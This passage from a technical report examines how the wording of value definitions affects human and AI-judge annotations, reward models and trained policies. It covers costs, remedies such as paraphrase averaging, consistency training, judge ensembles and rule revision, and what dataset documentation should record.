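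The effect of wording can depend on the model, and an average across models can hide this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, decomposed the uncertainty in an average safety score from three AI judges. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4%. A rewording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the effects nearly cancelled out on average. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found a similar dependence on the base model. Two interventions that left the weights unchanged flipped a Qwen model's answers more often than those of Llama and OLMo models, while two that changed the weights had almost the same average effect on all three.

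For some values, differences between replies may explain little of the variance in scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared language models' scores for the same texts and found that real differences between texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance on average, but only 13% for integrity.

The estimates also show where more data would help. For the difference between two wordings on one pair of replies, with $n_A$ groups of annotators per wording, $n_B$ base models and $n_S$ seeds, the error variance is

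$$2\left[\frac{\sigma^2_{WB}}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma^2_A}{n_A}+\frac{\sigma^2_S}{n_A n_B n_S}\right]$$

Two annotator groups, two base models and three seeds give 0.117. Doubling the annotator groups lowers this to 0.078, and doubling the base models lowers it to 0.088. Doubling the seeds is the cheapest change, but it lowers the figure only to 0.108.

### What each stage costs

The table assumes 2,000 training pairs, three judgements per pair in each group, and one judgement a minute. The wage is $14 an hour before platform fees, the rate *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its annotators.

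| Stage | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking definitions | A few reviewers | A few hours |
| Annotation | 4 definitions × 2 groups × 6,000 judgements | 800 hours, $11,200 |
| Reward models | 8 sets of labels × 2 base models × 3 seeds | 48 training runs |
| Policies | 4 definitions × 2 base models × 3 seeds | 24 longer training runs |
| Blind comparison | 300 prompts × 3 pairs of policies × 3 people | 45 hours, $630 |

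The computation required depends on the size of the models, but training a policy normally takes far more than training a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to generate new replies throughout training. Scoring the test pairs takes almost none by comparison. Testing five values would take about five times as much computation as testing one.

A small pilot can show whether to add prompts, judges or repetitions. In the safety study, Messing estimated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge.

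Reward models that agree on ordinary replies can still lead to different policies. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's replies after training than before. Training at least one policy for each of two paraphrases would help check whether the wording affects the policies.

### Which stages have researchers tested?

| Study | What changed | Annotations | Reward model | Policy |
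|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Layout of the task | Yes | Text classifiers only | No |
| Jeung and colleagues | Paraphrased robot instructions | No | Yes | No, only a choice among recorded attempts |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Seeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| *It's Just a Small Weapon* | Versions of a constitution | No, an AI judge scored replies | AI judge | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Question to annotators | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a simple game |

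Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to the full experiment. Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid and gains or loses points, then compared pairs of short routes. Nine people were asked "Which path do you prefer?", nine were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and nine were asked which path reflected better decision-making. The researchers fitted a reward function to each group's answers and computed the best way to play under it.

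The question about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices towards the points collected along the route. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Even so, the rewards learned from either question led to near-optimal play more often than those from the neutral question, as long as the learning method assumed the matching criterion. The researchers judged this last result from graphs, without a formal test.

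A follow-up with random teleportation shows why a developer should check for effects other than the intended one. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle might end up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Because the three questions had different meanings, the study measures responsiveness, not unwanted sensitivity. The game's scoring rules defined the right answer, so the researchers could calculate exactly how well each policy played. Fairness has no such rules, so a fairness project has to rely on the pairs with confirmed answers and the blind comparisons instead.

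## How can unwanted sensitivity be reduced?

Developers can reduce unwanted sensitivity at every stage, from drafting the definitions to training the reward model. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some make the reward model steadier by making it less useful. Developers should therefore test any remedy with both paraphrases and a contrasting definition.

### Settling the meaning before annotation

Rewriting a definition is easiest before annotation starts. If a label covers two ideas, the developer can split it, as the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire did with fairness. Annotators then answer two questions instead of one, and the reward model for each new label has fewer positive examples to learn from.

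If a label covers one idea with unclear edges, the developer can add rules about what to include and exclude. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, did this for ValueJudge, an AI judge that labels which of Schwartz's ten values a piece of advice relies on and whether the advice favours or opposes each one. They compared the judge's labels with human annotators' labels and corrected the definitions over several rounds. The table shows shortened versions of three corrected definitions beside looser descriptions from the same paper.

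| Value | Looser description | ValueJudge definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Comfort, enjoyment or avoiding pain | Pleasure or enjoyment, but not comfort, balance or stress relief unless enjoyment is the main goal |
| Benevolence | Care, guilt or responsibility towards someone close | The welfare of a specific close person, but not general kindness, compromise or politeness |
| Universalism | Fairness, preventing harm or the effect on many people | Concern beyond one's own group, but not general morality, kindness or responsibility |

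The looser descriptions guided a language model in writing test dilemmas, so they may differ from what the judge used before the revision, but they still help show the effect of the exclusions. For example, advising a tired nurse to take a warm bath fits the looser description of hedonism, but it fits the judge's definition only if the point of the bath is pleasure.

With the revised definitions, the judge agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62. Two people who labelled texts separately reached 0.81. Rakshit and colleagues give no figure for the judge before the revision, so we can't tell from their results whether the new definitions raised agreement. Running the judge with the old and new definitions on the same new texts would test this.

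Narrow definitions can also raise agreement by excluding contested cases. Suppose two annotators label 100 replies for care. They agree on 20 clear cases of care and 60 clear cases without it. The other 20 are debatable, and they agree on only half of those, five as care and five as not. Their kappa is 0.76. If a new rule tells them to leave the label out whenever they are unsure, they agree on all 100 replies and kappa rises to 1. The annotators still haven't settled what care means in the debatable cases, but the reward model now learns that none of those 20 replies is caring.

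ValueJudge's prompt tells the judge to leave a value out when uncertain. Its definitions of benevolence and universalism also both exclude general kindness, so advice to be patient with a nervous shop assistant might count as neither. A care reward built from these two labels could miss a lot of everyday care.

Some datasets leave out contested cases. Alizadeh and colleagues report that ETHICS, a widely used moral benchmark, includes only items on which enough annotators agreed, such as four out of five. Training a reward model on such data gives it no examples of the cases where the definition matters most.

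The objection applies only when a rule excludes cases that the reward model will later have to score. A developer who has decided that comfort isn't hedonism loses nothing by telling annotators so. Cases that the model will have to score need a ruling instead. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from Thai bar exams. The marking scheme gives a correct answer 7 or 8 points if its reasoning is good and 0 or 1 if its reasoning is unusable, but it has no rule for an answer that lacks the decisive citation. One examiner gave such an answer 1 point, the other two gave it 7 and 8, and three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. All six had seen the omission, so a closer reading wouldn't have helped, but one more sentence in the marking scheme might have.

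The developer can check whether a new definition has merely excluded hard cases by measuring agreement on all the original replies and reporting how often annotators use the label under each version.

A wording that makes answers more consistent may still be a poor choice if it biases them. In another test, Rakshit and colleagues asked a language model which values advice should encourage in 50 dilemmas. When the definitions described observable behaviour, 97.5% of its answers matched the most common answer across other changes to the prompt, compared with 92.2% for textbook definitions. The researchers kept the textbook definitions because the behavioural ones used phrases such as "I recommend", which could have biased the answers.

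### Piloting and mixing wordings during annotation

Developers have no reliable style guide for writing definitions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for AI judges on features such as sentence structure, length, verb choice and the layout of the criteria. None of these features consistently raised agreement between models. Human annotators may react differently, but the result supports piloting several wordings instead of refining only one.

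A pilot needs more than three wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a project that uses only one wording is subject to that wording's error, and that three wordings give only an imprecise estimate of how large such errors tend to be. If the effects of different wordings follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed value with three wordings, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. A pilot with ten wordings, 50 replies and five annotators per wording takes 2,500 judgements, or about 42 hours at one a minute.

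Annotators in the pilot should make the same judgement that the reward is meant to reflect. If the developer wants to penalise replies that people consider wrong, annotators should judge whether a reply is wrong, because asking them factual questions about its features can produce stricter labels.

For the main round, the developer can keep two or three wordings that mean the same thing and assign each annotator one at random. If each wording shifts a reply's score by an independent amount with variance $\sigma_W^2$, the average shift over $k$ wordings has variance $\sigma_W^2/k$. In the previous section's invented decomposition, wording and its combination with the base model contributed 0.08 to the variance between reward models. Three wordings would lower this to about 0.027. The number of judgements stays the same, so the extra cost is small. But averaging can't remove an error that all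 the wordings share, and a faulty wording is harder to spot when only a third of the labels use it.

The developer should also keep every individual label with the wording the annotator saw. If one of three wordings turns out to be faulty, the developer can then easily drop its labels and retrain, which wouldn't be possible with only the majority votes.

### Averaging over paraphrases when scoring

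An AI judge or text-conditioned reward model reads the definition itself, so the developer can average its scores over several paraphrases $d_1,\dots,d_k$:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y,d_j)$$

Averaging $k$ scores takes $k$ times as much computation as using one, and the extra computation grows quickly when a policy generates new replies throughout training. A developer can avoid most of it by using the averaged scores to label a dataset once and then training an ordinary reward model on that dataset.

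Another option is to fix the interpretation in advance. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns a scoring rubric into a locked specification before judging begins and adjusts the distribution of the scores afterwards. The scores were generally stable when the rubric was paraphrased or its criteria were listed in reverse order. The method's advantage over others was smaller when the rubric was already short and clear. All of these tests used one small model, GPT-4o mini.

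The main objection to averaging is that definitions with different meanings can produce a value that nobody defined. Suppose half the annotators judge the €1,000 bonus for Mira and Tom by equality and the other half by proportionality:

| Recommendation (Mira / Tom) | Equality | Proportionality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 / €500 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| €700 / €300 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| €900 / €100 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

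In this invented example, the averaged reward is highest for a split that doesn't come first under either definition. The developer didn't choose this compromise, though it may be attractive.

Averaging should include only wordings that people have confirmed to be equivalent. Small edits are safer than complete rewrites. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) limits its tests to typos, line breaks and synonyms. It argues that a judge prompt with fully rephrased sentences or a new structure is in effect a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability test.

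Deliberately combining different criteria can still be useful. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write scoring criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, an expert and an educator. They removed exact duplicates but kept criteria that conflicted. Across several models and benchmarks, the combined criteria picked the better response 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the strongest comparison method. Using the combined criteria as a training reward raised scores on two benchmarks by 1.7 and 3.4 points.

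These criteria all described parts of the same goal, a good answer, whereas equality and proportionality lead to opposite judgements of the same split. In Fu and colleagues' method, an idea also counts more if several roles mention it in different words. A moral reward built this way could favour equality just because more of its criteria mention equal shares. Separate rewards for equality and proportionality would avoid this.

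### Training for equal scores on texts of equal meaning

Developers can also train a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, had a language model paraphrase each response $y$ in a training set to produce $\tilde y$. If $s$ is the human score, they minimised

$$\left(r(x,y)-s\right)^2+\alpha\left(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

The first term fits the human scores, and the second penalises a difference in score between the original and its paraphrase. $\alpha$ is set to 10. The resulting model was tested on an existing benchmark, altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks. The table shows how often each model preferred the better response.

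| Type of question | Standard model: original → altered | Consistency-trained model: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The consistency-trained model lost less accuracy than the standard model on every kind of question when the texts were altered, but it was less accurate on the original texts. On safety, the category closest to moral judgement, it was less accurate even on the altered texts. Wu and colleagues suggest this was because the training data had no explicit safety examples. A project on care should therefore paraphrase replies about care rather than rely on general chat data.

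The results for paraphrases alone were mixed. The loss of accuracy shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points on chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 points on safety, but it barely changed on difficult chat (6.6 and 6.4 points) and grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points on reasoning. A simpler method, which adds the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human scores, lost only 2.4 points on safety and started from a slightly higher accuracy of 79.8%.

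The researchers also used each reward model to choose among 64 replies to each prompt, and fine-tuned a policy on the chosen replies. The consistency-trained reward model produced the better result in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so its preferences could have influenced both the paraphrases and the judgements.

#### Can consistency training make a model ignore meaning?

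A reward model can satisfy the consistency term perfectly by giving every reply the same score. Training on the human scores discourages this, but with a large $\alpha$ the model may still give similar scores to replies that really differ. Faulty paraphrases make the problem worse. If the paraphrasing model turns "you abandoned your mother" into "you gave your mother some space", training on the pair pushes the reward model to score the two alike. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand.

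The lower accuracy on the original questions is consistent with a loss of responsiveness. It could also mean that the standard model had partly learned quirks of the benchmark, as Wu and colleagues suspect. Their experiments test stability under paraphrase but not responsiveness, so the results don't show whether responsiveness fell.

Developers can reduce the risk by training on both paraphrases and edits that change the meaning. If the reward model reads only the prompt and the reply, they could pair each paraphrased reply with a near copy that means something else, such as "visit your mother on Sunday" with "don't visit your mother on Sunday".

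For a text-conditioned model, the same idea applies to definitions. Take two replies, where the first is better under definition $d$ and the second is better under a contrasting definition $d^*$. Let $g_d=r(x,y_1,d)-r(x,y_2,d)$ be the gap under $d$, and let $d'$ be a paraphrase of $d$. A suitable loss is

$$-\log\sigma(g_d)-\log\sigma(-g_{d^*})+\alpha\left(g_d-g_{d'}\right)^2$$

A model that ignores the definition has the same gap $g$ under all three texts. Its consistency term is zero, but its first two terms add up to at least $2\log 2$, about 1.39, whatever $g$ is. Only a model that uses the definition can make that sum smaller. Wu and colleagues paraphrased replies, not definitions, so this version still needs testing. It also requires labels for each pair under both definitions, which roughly doubles the annotation for those pairs.

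### Combining several judges

Since a rewording can make one AI judge stricter and another more lenient, averaging several judges should cancel part of its effect. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining judges gives a better training reward in general. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, kept the scoring rubrics fixed and changed only the judges. The table gives the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

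| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same two, ignoring disputed replies | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same two, ignoring disputed replies | 0.364 |

A plain average of the judges' ratings did worse than DeepSeek, the better judge, did alone. Weighting the ratings by confidence alone didn't beat DeepSeek either. Each weight is 1 divided by 1 plus the variance of the judge's rating, calculated from the probabilities the judge gives to each rating from 1 to 5. A judge that is certain gets a weight of 1, and one that is split evenly between 2 and 4 gets 0.5.

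The gains appeared when Liu and colleagues ignored replies whose two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. They gave each of these replies the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt, so it had no direct effect on training. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of replies.

The best result scored 0.025 higher than the best single judge, but the method looks fragile. On a sample of 1,000 questions, raising the threshold for a dispute from 1.2 to 1.4 points lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, below the 0.314 from a plain average. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on questions from the same benchmark. Their confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling questions, not from repeated training. On science questions, where they trained with five seeds, the gain was only 0.006 and not statistically significant.

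The study never varied the rubrics' wording, so it can't show how much combining judges reduces sensitivity to wording. To measure this, a developer would need to reword the definition and compare the combined score's flip rate with each judge's. They would also need to run the same prompt repeatedly, because *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge's ordinary noise contributes to the disagreement.

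Ignoring disagreements between judges raises the same problem as excluding contested cases from a definition. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one judge may have correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. When judges are scoring care, the missed problem could be a cruel remark at the end of a polite reply. Sending disputed replies to human annotators would keep such problems from being ignored. Human review is practical when judges label a dataset once, but too slow when they score new replies throughout training.

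### Revising written rules

When an AI judge applies written rules, a developer can search automatically for wordings that different readers interpret the same way. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five language models whether chatbot replies complied with each of 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. For a rule about equality and fair treatment, there was such disagreement on more than 85% of replies.

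To revise a rule, they had one model judge each reply 12 times, each time with a different method of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. If a share $p$ of these simulated readers says that a reply complies, their disagreement is the entropy

$$D=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. In one version of the method, a second model proposed ten rewrites per round, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest average entropy. In another, they trained the rewriting model to reduce entropy, with a penalty for changing too much of the text. They then measured the results on 5,000 new conversations:

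| Original rule for a reply | Revised rule | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe on these rights | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |

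One dissenter among 12 readers gives an entropy of about 0.41. Disagreement over the first rule therefore fell from the equivalent of one dissenter on every reply to one on about 8% of replies.

These improvements are large, but part of the gain probably arose because three of the five revised rules replaced a duty with a prohibition, which any harmless reply clearly satisfies. Most of the seven people who compared the rules saw no substantial change of meaning in the chosen revisions. But He and colleagues themselves describe the difference between opposing torture and not condoning it as a shift in meaning, although their text and their list of rules differ on which version came first.

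A rule that every reply satisfies has zero entropy but is useless as a reward. Anyone who revises a care definition in this way should also record what share of replies pass and check that replies people consider caring still score higher than neutral ones.

He et al. also tried leaving the rule unchanged and telling all five models to interpret it by the same method. This usually reduced disagreement, though the best method depended on the rule. For care, a developer might tell every judge to count emotional as well as physical harm. This takes little effort, but choosing between a narrow and a broad reading is itself a moral decision.

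Agreement doesn't guarantee that readers have understood a rule as its author intended. He and colleagues also note that people sometimes value ambiguity. A vague commitment to fairness may be the only one that a divided group can accept. Legal systems partly address this problem by having agencies translate broad statutes into detailed regulations. A developer could similarly publish a broad principle and write a more precise definition for training.

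Clearer principles can make two ways of applying them agree more often without making an AI judge much better at predicting what people want. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote principles to explain which of two responses people preferred, then rewrote the weaker principles using examples where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between an AI judge that read the whole list and a majority vote of the separate principles rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The judge's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, although the majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%.

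### What should a dataset's documentation record?

A published definition doesn't always describe what the labels measure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between the correctness and overall helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2*, the dataset on which Wu and colleagues trained their reward models. When AI judges applied a written criterion about facts and errors, their agreement with the correctness labels was only 0.16 to 0.30 on a version of kappa for rating scales, compared with 0.58 to 0.69 for verbosity. A dataset with labels for care should therefore report how closely those labels correlate with general approval, as well as how it defines care.

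The documentation should also give reasons for the wording. He et al. point out that legislatures leave records that help courts interpret a law, while developers who write principles for AI usually don't. If a team excluded comfort from the definition of hedonism because annotators kept marking advice about sleep as hedonism, a sentence saying so would help later users decide whether the label covers advice about a warm bath.

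| What to record | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, with definitions, examples, questions, answer options and screen layout | To repeat the annotation or change one part of it |
| Each individual label, with the wording the annotator saw and the order of the items | To compare wordings or remove a faulty one |
| Every version of a definition, the reason for each change, and agreement before and after on the same items | To see whether a revision helped |
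| Items that the team discarded, and the rule for discarding them | To find out whether agreement depends on leaving out hard cases |
| The rule that turns answers into rewards, including the treatment of neutral answers | To rebuild the reward under another rule |
| The name, version, settings and full prompt of any AI judge | To rerun the judge or replace it |
| Flip rates for paraphrases, repeated runs and contrasting definitions | To judge both stability and responsiveness |

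Most of this is easy to save during the project, and much of it is impossible to reconstruct later. Individual labels need some care because a person's moral judgements can reveal their politics or religion. A public dataset should replace annotators' names with random codes and leave out combinations of personal details that could identify someone.
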